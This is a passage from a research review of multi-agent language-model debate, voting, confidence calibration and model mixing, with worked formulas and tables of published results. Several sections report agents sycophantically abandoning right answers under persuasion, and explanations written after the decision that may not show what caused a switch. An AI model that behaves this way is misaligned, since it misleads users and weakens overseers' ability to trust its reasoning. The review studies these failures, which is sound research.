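The theorem also assumes that each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Panels of different models usually don't meet this condition. Suppose one agent has counts of 18 and 2, so it is right 90% of the time and hard to sway, while another has counts of 1 and 1. After they read each other's answers, their expected accuracies become 88.2% and 60%. Their average rises from 70% to 74.1% because the less accurate agent's accuracy changes much more.

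Discussion lowers average accuracy if the less accurate agent is harder to sway. With counts of 10 and 10 for that agent and 1.8 and 0.2 for the more accurate one, the average falls from 70% to 65.9%. In this model, a mixed panel therefore gains from discussion only if its more accurate agents are harder to sway. This may partly explain why the average agent in ReConcile's mixed panel gained about 5 points over two rounds, although that system also gave its agents corrective explanations.

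*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proves that debate doesn't change expected accuracy even when agents give their own answers more or less weight than the others', as long as all agents have the same probabilities of giving each answer. Hiding who wrote which answer therefore can't raise expected accuracy in the paper's model of debate, although it may remove a bias.

Other researchers avoid the theorem by changing what the agents know or what they are asked to do. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives agents different information, so each can learn from the others something its own prompt didn't include. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the theorem needs a fixed list of possible answers, which creative writing doesn't have. Choi and colleagues did try debate on 30 news summaries and found little change in how closely the summaries matched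 the reference texts.

Theory doesn't rule out a benefit from debate, even on questions with a fixed list of answers. Yoa and colleagues contrast the martingale theorem with a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues. In Hu's theorem, agents use the discussion to infer an underlying concept that explains the answers, and debate beats a majority vote under certain conditions. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what agents learn from one another. Experiments are needed to determine which one applies to a given panel.

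### Using the majority to protect right answers

If discussion produces as many new errors as corrections, a debate can improve by protecting answers that are already right. Choi and colleagues first tested an ideal version of this with an answer key. Once an agent gave the right answer, the system kept that answer unchanged for the rest of the debate. After five rounds of full debate, the Qwen panel scored 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate.

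This result depends on an answer key, which no real system has. It also overstates what better discussion could achieve, because agents get several attempts and keep any correct answer. On a two-option question, an agent guessing at random each round would almost always end up right if the debate lasted long enough.

The practical versions use the majority answer in place of the answer key. In one, an agent whose answer matches the majority keeps it. In the other, each agent adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise answers again. After five rounds, these rules scored 75.2% and 75.8%. Both clearly beat ordinary debate, but the vote on the first answers had already scored 76.9%. On the six tests other than arithmetic, the second rule and the vote scored about the same, at 73.4% and 73.2%.

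These rules struggle to beat the vote because they add no new evidence about which answer is right, as the example of the five agents with counts of 3 and 2 shows. The majority is right 68.3% of the time and each agent 60%, so following the majority makes the average agent more accurate. But if every agent did so, the final vote would return the first vote's answer and still be right 68.3% of the time.

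### Diverse first answers and trained confidence

Zhu and colleagues tried to add such evidence by changing both the answers that start the debate and how agents use them. Their system samples ten answers from one model and chooses five that include as many different answers as possible. The agents debate for four rounds, giving a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer, and the system then takes a majority vote.

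In the theory, confidence replaces the equal counts. An answer given with confidence w adds w to its count instead of 1. Suppose the agents with counts of 3 and 2 give an average confidence of 0.8 when they are right and 0.5 when they are wrong. Their five answers then add an average of 5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the right answer and 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the wrong one. The expected share on the right answer rises from 60% to about

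(3 + 2.4) / (5 + 2.4 + 1.0) ≈ 64%.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief in the right answer rises in this way if confidence is correlated with correctness. This makes the belief a submartingale, a process whose expected value never falls. Their proof treats an average of ratios as a ratio of averages, which is not exact, but the conclusion holds if more confident answers are consistently more accurate.

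The researchers used reinforcement learning to calibrate the agents' confidence. If w is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward for calibration is proportional to

ln(w) for a right answer and ln(1 − w) for a wrong one.

A model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. Lin and Hooi had instead corrected the confidence scores after the model produced them. A second stage of training rewarded agents for reaching the right answer after reading the others' answers and confidence scores, to teach them to use those scores.

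At first, the agents stopped responding to one another and wrote only a final answer. The researchers had to add a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced" to keep the discussion going. The short answers suggest that the agents could earn the main reward without writing out an argument, although reinforcement learning can also shorten answers as a side effect.

The table shows averages over six tests, calculated from the published scores. The last row is a control in which agents learned to combine answers without a reward for confidence.

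| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate with diverse first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Diverse first answers, trained without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |

The full method beat the vote on every test for both models, by about two points on average. The tests included GPQA and a set of difficult school science questions, neither of which the researchers had used in training. Most of the improvement came from the confidence training. Adding diverse first answers gained another half a point for Qwen and nothing for Llama.

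Choosing diverse starting answers raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five was right, from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. Qwen's increase is surprisingly large, given that the average number of different answers per question rose by only 0.16. Nearly three quarters of the added answers would have to be right, even though five ordinary samples had missed them.

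Selecting for diversity can also make the right answer less common. Suppose seven of ten samples give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong answer. The most diverse choice of five contains all three wrong answers and only two copies of the right one, so the right answer's share falls from 70% to 40%. Agents that only counted answers would do worse with this selection. Zhu and colleagues' proof that diversity helps excludes this problem by assuming that having more distinct answers never lowers the chance of success. In ordinary debates, they found only a very weak link between diversity and the gain from debating, with correlations of 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

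The comparison with voting has two gaps. First, the full method makes 30 calls per question, while the vote uses five answers, and the paper does not report a vote over even the ten candidates that the method samples. Second, it does not report a confidence-weighted vote on the first answers. If training makes confidence a good guide to correctness, a weighted vote could use it without any discussion. The results therefore show that trained agents can gain from debate, but not whether a larger or weighted vote would work as well.

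### Recovering an answer the vote missed

Zhao and colleagues divide debate's gain over the vote into three parts. Let h be the share of questions on which the first vote is wrong but some agent is right, u the share on which no agent is right, and v the share on which the vote is right. Then

gain = h × R + u × I − v × L,

where R is the share of the missed answers that debate recovers, I the share of questions in the second group on which it finds a new right answer, and L the share of right votes that it spoils. A judge choosing among fixed answers faces the same trade-off without the middle term. More diverse first answers increase h, but this helps only if the agents can recognise the right answer once they see it.

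Debate doesn't always improve on the first vote. With OLMo 3 7B on MATH-500, there were 3% to 6% of all questions where the vote was wrong but at least one agent had the right answer. All four panels still scored lower after the debate than on their first vote.

Discussion did help over a wider set of tests. Zhao and colleagues applied the same final step, a vote followed by a judge, after each round. This step raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5% when applied to the first answers, but accuracy reached 78.3% after two rounds of discussion and 78.5% after three. The judge alone can't account for the additional gain of about two points, though the later rounds also used more model calls.

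A comparison with a larger vote partly corrects for that. Four Qwen3 4B agents averaged 74.8% over eight tests after three rounds of debate, which takes 16 answers, while a vote over 20 samples averaged 71.6%. With OLMo 3 7B, debate averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%. Most of debate's lead with Qwen came from a set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50.0% and the vote 30.0%. Without that set, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

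Zhao and colleagues also built more varied panels by adding small random changes to a model's weights and choosing copies that got different questions right. In five repeated runs, this raised the score of ordinary debate by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the model and on whether the selection used labelled questions. Copies of one model can therefore supply useful variety, although the gain is modest.

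### Training agents to judge what they read

Liu and colleagues add the agent's own assessment of the arguments to the counting model. After reading the others, an agent adds m extra counts, of which b go to the right answer on average. Its expected share on the right answer becomes

p + (b − mp) / (S + m + n).

Accuracy rises if the assessment is better than the agent's existing belief and stays flat if it is no better, in which case b equals mp. For the agents with counts of 3 and 2, suppose the assessment adds two counts and puts an average of 1.5 on the right answer. Expected accuracy rises from 60% to 62.5% in one round. Later gains are smaller because S keeps growing, and the agents' votes become more correlated, so accuracy can rise at first and then fall.

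To improve this assessment, they trained each model on problems where its own solutions disagreed. The model solved a problem several times, read two of its solutions and answered again, earning a reward if the new answer was right. In the most successful version, the two solutions led to the model's two most common answers and were shown in random order so that it couldn't learn to favour one position.

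The researchers then ran five agents for one round on four sets of mathematics problems. With Qwen3 8B trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, the vote on the first answers averaged 54.2% and debate averaged 53.6%. After training on disagreements, the vote averaged 56.7% and debate 61.6%, a lead of 4.9 points for debate. With the same training, debate led by 3.5 points for Qwen3 4B and 1.7 for Qwen2.5 3B.

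Almost all of the 8B model's gain came from three small competition sets with 30 or 40 problems each. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, debate added only 0.2 points. Each debate produced ten answers, while the vote before it used five. A vote over four samples from the trained model answering alone scored 88.4% on MATH-500, compared with 88.2% for the debate. On all three competition sets, a vote over 32 of its samples beat the debate by 2.2 to 5.6 points.

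## Why do models give up right answers during a debate?

During a debate, some agents correct their mistakes while others give up right answers. Let p be the share of answers that are right before a round, c the share of wrong answers that agents correct, and v the share of right answers that they abandon. The round then changes the average agent's accuracy by

(1 − p)c − pv.

Accuracy rises only if c / v is greater than p / (1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are right, c is the rate at which agents correct wrong answers, and v is the rate at which they abandon right ones. When 60% of the answers are right, c has to be more than 1.5 times v.

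*The Cost of Consensus* reports that ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B debating difficult MMLU questions abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. Because about 60 of every 100 answers were right, the number of answers abandoned nearly equaled the number corrected.

| Before the round | Answers | Share that change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 12.9% | 7.7 become wrong |
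| Wrong | 40 | 18.9% | 7.6 become right |

The paper calls this exchange constructive because the correction rate is higher, and attributes the panel's poor result to the final vote. But the average agent also gained little, scoring 57.3% alone and 59.9% after the debate.

### Would the agents have changed their answers anyway?

An agent may change its answer simply because the system asks it again. *The Cost of Consensus* tested this by comparing debate with two controls. In the first, isolated self-correction, each agent saw its own previous answer and an instruction to revise it, but nothing from the other agents. In the second, each agent saw solutions to unrelated problems. Debate and both controls used ten copies of one model, two rounds of revision and a majority vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which consists of GSM8K problems with larger, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which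 covers five subjects, including college physics and formal logic.

| Test and model | Single call | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
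| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Debate scored lower than self-correction in all six comparisons and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Even agents shown solutions to unrelated problems scored higher than debating agents in five of the six, so the gains over a single call came from revising and voting rather than from what the agents told one another.

Some of the differences are uncertain. Llama's are small enough to be due to chance. Qwen scored six points lower with debate than with self-correction on MMLU-Hard, but that gap disappeared when the researchers made sampling more random, with debate at 61.7% and self-correction at 60.0%.

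Conformity probably doesn't explain Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard. Its agents abandoned 70% of their right answers, but they agreed with one another less after debate than after self-correction. A limit of 350 tokens per answer may have contributed. On MMLU-Hard, the same limit made 82% of Ministral's final debate answers unreadable, and raising it to 1,024 tokens cut debate's deficit from 26.3 points to 3.3. The GSM-Hard runs kept the 350-token limit, but nearly all of their answers were readable.

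The paper also reports that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the panel's most common answer. This figure seems to include agents that already held that answer. On the same test, 87.2% of the agents gave their panel's most common answer before any discussion.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of re-answering, seeing other agents' answers and seeing their reasoning. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each agent then answered those questions again under three separate conditions, starting from its first answer each time. Agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they learned nothing about the other agents, 46.9% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the others' reasoning. Much of the switching therefore needed no discussion.

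The next table assigns each change to the smallest amount of information that produced it.

| What the agent needed to switch | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to answer again | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| The other agents' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Their reasoning as well | 166 | 146 | 175 |

When agents answered again, they corrected 275 more answers than they lost. They corrected a net 54 more after seeing other agents' answers, but the agents that switched only after reading the reasoning lost 20 more right answers than they gained.

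GPT-4o didn't copy other agents blindly, though. Of the agents that kept a wrong answer when answering again, 49% had no other agent with the right answer. When a right answer was available, about 33% of wrong agents switched to a right answer, while 24% of right agents switched to a wrong one. These rates are adjusted for how many other agents supported the agent's first answer.

That selectivity helped individual agents but not the panel. On the disputed questions, agents averaged 42.2% accuracy after re-answering and 45.9% after a full exchange of reasoning. The majority vote over all 4,900 questions was 77.35% accurate in both cases. Compared with re-answering, the exchange corrected 107 wrong votes but made 107 right votes wrong, and it used 57% more tokens. An agent that joins an already correct majority becomes more accurate without changing the vote.

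### Strong models, weak models and logic puzzles

A strong agent can also give up a right answer when debating weaker ones. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten three-agent panels made from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion, using samples of 100 questions and five runs.

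| Panel | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Average of all ten panels | −3.4 | −3.4 | +0.3 |

The vote was less accurate after debate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and some that kept their answer in the first round of discussion gave it up in the second. Some of the losses may have causes other than persuasion. Three copies of Mistral scored 24.4% on MMLU after debating, about the same as guessing among four options, which could mean that some of their answers were missing or unreadable.

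*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) found similar failures with the larger models Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. On questions where the agents first disagreed and at least one was right, three-agent debates without a judge failed to end with every agent right 27% to 37% of the time on MMLU-Pro and 43% to 52% of the time on CommonsenseQA. This measure is strict because it also counts debates that ended in a split where a vote could still have picked the right answer. On MMLU-Pro, the three-agent debates beat the best single agent by 2.3 to 6.5 points, but the comparison doesn't include a vote on the first answers.

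Debate worked much better on the logic puzzles in Wu and colleagues' study. Each puzzle has several players, each of whom is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents work out every player's role from the players' statements. They first solve the puzzle alone, then discuss one player at a time, revising their answer for that player before moving on. The standard panel was GPT-5 nano, Qwen-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

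The panel's vote solved 17.3% of four-player puzzles before discussion and 69.3% afterwards. With eight players, it went from 3.3% to 36.0%. An agent can check a proposed set of roles against the statements, so it has a better chance of recognising a right answer than on a commonsense question. The panels were also uneven. Before discussion, the average agent solved 35.3% of the four-player puzzles, twice as many as the vote, which suggests that two weak agents were outvoting a strong one. Discussion let the weak agents adopt the strong one's solutions. But the study didn't test agents that answered again without discussion, so some of the gain may come from going through each puzzle again player by player.

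Few agents that started a round in a wrong majority ended it with the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. Agents that started in a correct majority ended the round right more than 97% of the time. Switching from a wrong majority to the right answer was the change most strongly associated with solving the puzzle.

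### What persuades an agent to switch?

Yao and colleagues attribute models giving up right answers to sycophancy, an excessive tendency to agree. Models may acquire this tendency when developers train them to produce answers that people approve of. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it, because they varied the panels and prompts rather than the training.

Giving way to a majority can also be sensible. In the split debates that He and colleagues studied, the lone agent was right only about a quarter of the time.

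Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, examined when agents switch answers during a debate. Three copies of a model debated. Whenever an agent had changed its answer, the researchers deleted its written reasoning and made it answer immediately after reading the other agents' messages. With Qwen3.5 9B, this immediate answer matched the agent's eventual new answer in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% when agents changed their answers without seeing anyone else's. The gap was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B (52.4% against 35.4%) and similar in size for Gemma 4 E4B (48.5% against 12.6%). This suggests that in many debates the agent writes its explanation after the decision, so the explanation may not reveal what caused the switch.

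When Qwen was shown another agent's explanation without the final answer, its preference shifted about twice as much as when it was shown the answer alone. All three models responded more to a speaker's stated track record than to professional status, and a speaker described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than one with no description. If a system shows agents one another's track records, those records will influence the agents' answers before they influence the vote.

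Wrong explanations can be persuasive too. Hao and colleagues gave models one message supporting a wrong answer in each of 500 cases, chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| Message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer with text that didn't address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
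| Answer with a plausible wrong explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Every model was most easily persuaded by a plausible explanation, while empty text made DeepSeek less likely to switch. The table exaggerates GPT-4o's weakness because the researchers selected the cases for that model. In a separate test of about 14,000 cases where three of the four agents backed a wrong answer, Qwen3-Plus was only 2.1 points less likely than GPT-4o to give up a right answer.

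### Why do agents rarely change their opinions?

In Qian's September 2026 experiment, agents hardly ever switched positions. The panels used three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. They discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues in groups of two or three. For each reply, Qian told the agent to seek common ground, gave no instruction about tone, or told it to test the other position and avoid easy agreement.

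Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to use a friendly tone and in 10% to 19% when told to use a hostile one. But their first and last answers were the same option in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

Qian also secretly told some agents in the mixed panels to oppose the message they were answering. Agents that received these objections reported strong agreement in 6.3% of their replies, compared with 50.0% in ordinary debates. Even so, only 7.7% changed their option, up from 6.4% without the forced objections.

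Part of the contrast with Hao and colleagues comes from which questions each study counted. Qian included questions on which the agents agreed from the start. For example, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Hao and colleagues counted only disputed questions, and a full exchange of reasoning changed 50.6% of the answers to those. If their agents had kept every answer on the undisputed questions, it would have changed 10.7% of all answers, which is much closer to Qian's 3.4% to 7.8%.

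The tasks and models differ as well. A survey question has no calculation to check, and agents with the same information may have little to learn from one another. The models were also newer and reasoned before each reply. Because the questions have no right answers, the experiment can't show whether these models would resist a bad argument or ignore a good one. But it shows that a transcript full of agreement or objections is poor evidence of whether a model changed its answer.

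### Confidence after the discussion

After agents discuss a question, the confidence each one states partly reflects how many of the others agree with it. A vote weighted by that confidence therefore counts agreement twice, in the number of votes and in their weights.

Suppose one agent answers "no" with a calibrated confidence of 0.9 and two independent agents answer "yes" at 0.7. Under the log-odds formula, "no" wins by 2.20 to 1.69. The two "yes" agents then read each other's answers and treat their agreement as new evidence. Each combines the two 0.7s and raises its confidence to about 0.84, which gives it a weight of 1.69. If the third agent doesn't change, "yes" now wins by about 3.4 to 2.2, although no agent has added any evidence. ReConcile can make this error because it takes its weights from the agents' latest confidences.

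In *The Cost of Consensus*, agents that were right stated slightly higher confidence than agents that were wrong, but the gap was smaller after debate than after self-correction in all six comparisons. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, the gap was 1.4 points out of 100 after debate and 4.2 after self-correction. Stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness even in the first answers, where the gaps were only 1.6 to 4.6 points.

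*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports a small change in the other direction, with confidence separating right answers from wrong ones better in the second round (0.606, where 0.5 is chance) than in the first (0.535). This doesn't rule out double counting. If the majority is usually right, confidence that follows the majority will separate right answers from wrong ones better, but it will add little information beyond the vote count. Second-round confidence also correlated more strongly with first-round confidence (0.69) than with being right (0.10).

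Batra and colleagues used the formula for correlated votes from the previous section to measure how much independence the votes lose, on questions where the agents initially disagreed. After twelve rounds of debate, three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters (an implied correlation of 0.90 to 0.97), so their agreement was little better evidence than a single vote. Agents that reconsidered alone for as many rounds were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

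A system can avoid much of the double counting by setting the weights from each agent's confidence before it reads the other agents' answers. If an agent later switches, its first confidence no longer applies to its new answer, so the simplest version applies the weights to the first answers. A less drastic option is to check each change of answer, as Elahi and colleagues do, using the confidences from before and after the debate.

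### Can a system protect right answers?

Hiding the majority from the agents, one possible remedy, did not improve accuracy in *The Cost of Consensus*. Qwen scored 60.7% on MMLU-Hard whether agents saw all nine answers or only two chosen at random, which usually conceals the overall count. Showing only two answers used less than half the tokens. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, hiding the agents' identities changed accuracy by at most one or two points on three tests. Hiding messages from earlier rounds lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 78.8% on one of these, a test of whether a text supports a claim.

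Instructions meant to keep agents from giving up right answers have had weak results. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would earn a point for each right answer and should maximise their total. This did not significantly reduce switches from right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases such switches increased. Free-MAD's instructions to resist the majority raised the accuracy of the final vote by 1.6 points, much less than its scoring rule did.

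Hao and colleagues tried a more selective version, giving a prompt that encouraged independence only to the 20% of agents they predicted were most likely to adopt another agent's answer. Among these agents, switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 points, but switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not measurably improve. When the researchers instead used the answer key to select agents that were right and at high risk of switching, the prompt raised those agents' accuracy by 14.6 points. A real system doesn't have that key, and a prompt that discourages agents from switching also makes them more likely to keep wrong answers.

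Yao and colleagues varied the agents' personalities on an eight-step scale, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony. Panels of only peacemakers did worst, and panels that mixed the two did best. The researchers found the best pairings by searching many combinations, so the advantage of those pairings may shrink on new questions.

The simplest protection is to vote on the agents' first answers, before debate can change them. *The Cost of Consensus* reports 100 cases in which Ministral on GSM-Hard succeeded with self-correction but failed with debate. In 56 of them, most agents were right at the start, so a vote on the first answers could have produced the right result.

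Voting on the agents' first answers also misses any corrections that discussion would have made. In Batra and colleagues' tests, three rounds of debate beat the first vote by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 for Llama, though the Llama gain is uncertain. But the debate used twelve answers and the vote only three, so a larger vote might have closed the gap. Debate also left all three agents agreeing on a wrong answer more often than separate reconsideration did, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. When Hao and colleagues had each GPT-4o agent reconsider disputed questions alone, the vote's score rose from 76.2% to 77.35%, the same as with debate. This used 28% more tokens than the first vote, while debate used twice as many.

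## How much does mixing different models add?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares. Different models ought to fail on different questions, so a mixed panel should gain more from voting. How much more depends on how different the models' errors are and how much accuracy the panel loses by including models weaker than its best one.

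### When wrong answers coincide

Suppose three agents answer the same ten questions and each gets eight right. They make six errors in total, and the score of a majority vote depends on how many of those errors are on the same questions.

| Where the errors fall | Majority vote |
|---|---|
| On six different questions | 10 of 10 |
| At random, independently | about 9 of 10 |
| All three agents miss the same two questions | 8 of 10 |
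| Each pair of agents misses one question together | 7 of 10 |

In the last row, the vote scores lower than every agent. That row assumes the two mistaken agents choose the same wrong answer. If they choose different ones, the three answers tie, a random pick is right a third of the time, and the expected score rises to 8. Voting is therefore less accurate both when models miss the same questions and when they give the same wrong answer.

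### How similar are different models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with one third if they picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

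Two models from the same developer were more likely to agree on wrong answers, but accuracy had a larger effect on the first leaderboard. Sharing a developer added 2.2 percentage points to the agreement rate there, while agreement rose by about 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 points, a shared base architecture another 7.6, and higher accuracy about 5. Models with different brand names may also not be different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

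Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models with accuracies of 90% and 80% on four-option questions answered independently, they would agree by chance with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.727. If they actually agree 85% of the time, κ is about 0.45. The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option instead of only their final choices. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests they used.

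Faulty test questions may explain part of this rise. If 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers all of those questions correctly loses 3 points. Those questions make up 6% of the apparent errors of a model scoring 50%, but 30% of those of a model scoring 90%, and all good models will be marked wrong for the same answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option and were marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Such extreme cases were rare, though, and most of the questions that all 37 models missed had a correct key.

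*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports the most recent large measurement, from a pool of 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of fairly easy tests, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it averaged 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them. The formula for correlated votes is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their errors. By this formula, three models from one family are equivalent to 1.46 independent voters on the easier tests and 1.66 on MMLU-Pro, while three from different families are equivalent to 1.56 and 1.70. Mixing families therefore adds a tenth of an independent voter or less. Pavlíček and colleagues found something similar in fact-checking, where an auditor from a different family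 than the judge was no more independent of it than one from the same family.

Chen argues that these correlations are the wrong thing to measure, because a vote cannot be right when every model is wrong. If β is the share of such questions, no vote, weighted or not, can exceed an accuracy of 1 − β. With 67 models, including GPT-5.5, β was 5.2% on MATH-500, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations. The estimate is based on only 17 problems. MATH-500 is easy for most strong models, so some of the 17 may reflect errors in the answer key or in the program that matched answers.

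β doesn't show how well a vote will do, however. Take three agents and four yes-or-no questions, with each agent right on two. In one arrangement, all three are right on one question and exactly one is right on each of the others. Some agent is always right, so β is zero, but the vote gets only one question of four. In another, all three are wrong on one question and exactly two are right on each of the others. β is now 25%, yet the vote gets three of four. The correlation between any two agents is zero in both arrangements.

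### Three comparisons for one panel

Researchers compare mixed panels with the average member, with the best member, or with repeated samples of the best member. A panel can easily beat the average member without beating either the best member or repeated samples of it.

For three agents and a yes-or-no question, the relationship is exact. Let g be the share of questions on which exactly one agent is wrong, and b the share on which exactly one is right. When one agent is wrong, the vote is right and the average agent is right two thirds of the time, so voting gains a third. When only one agent is right, voting loses a third. When all agree, voting changes nothing. Therefore

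vote accuracy = average accuracy + (g − b) / 3.

A mixed panel beats its average member whenever g is larger than b. It beats its best member only if (g − b) / 3 exceeds the gap between the best member's accuracy and the average. To beat a vote over repeated samples from the best member, (g − b) / 3 has to exceed that gap plus the accuracy that voting adds to those samples.

The next table shows this calculation for three panels, under the optimistic assumption that their members err independently. The best model is also assumed to answer 60% of the questions correctly every time, 10% incorrectly every time, and the remaining 30% correctly two times in three.

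| Accuracies | Average member | Best member | Three samples of the best | Mixed vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.2 | 89.6 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 73.3 | 80.0 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 82.2 | 74.4 |

Mixing models is clearly worthwhile when the members are equally good. If two of them are ten points worse, the panel has almost no advantage over sampling the best model three times. With the weakest pair, the panel still beats its average member by 7.7 points but scores 5.6 points below its best member alone.

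Log-odds weights would bring the last panel back to 80% accuracy, but only by always following its best member, so the weak agents would use compute without improving accuracy. A weak agent is more useful alongside two strong ones, because it can settle their disagreements. Three independent agents, two with 80% accuracy and one with 60%, reach 83.2% by voting.

### Repeated samples of the strongest model

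Much of the case for mixing models comes from *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Its system of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. In this test, a GPT-4-based judge compares each response with GPT-4's, and the score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for response length.

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the different models with six samples from the strongest one, a method they called Self-MoA. The table also lists the individual models' scores, to allow all three comparisons. The MMLU questions are a corrected subset, and the last row averages MMLU, mathematics and code.

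| Test and models mixed | Average member | Best member | Six samples of the best, merged | Mixture, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, six models | 37.3 | 53.1 | 65.7 | 59.1 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B | 66.3 | 66.4 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| Three tasks, Qwen2-Math 7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 52.7 | 54.7 | 59.7 | 60.0 |

On AlpacaEval, the mixture scored 21.8 points above its average member and 6.0 above its best, but 6.6 below repeated samples from a single model. The six models' individual scores varied widely, from 25.4 to 53.1. In the last row of the table, each model had a different specialty, which should favour mixing. The mixture there led repeated sampling by only 0.35 points, and it was the best of 13 mixtures that Li and colleagues tried.

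Self-MoA can involve more than one model. A Qwen model merged the answers in every row, including those sampled from another model, so two models contributed to each score in the fourth column. When Qwen2 7B merged six of its own MMLU answers, it scored 69.0%, less than the mixture's 70.7%. Having a second model merge the samples may therefore have raised the scores in the fourth column.

To separate ability from diversity, Li and colleagues ran about 70 combinations of models and sampling settings on each of three tests. They fitted the final score t to the average accuracy q of the proposed answers and their diversity d:

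t = αq + βd + γ.

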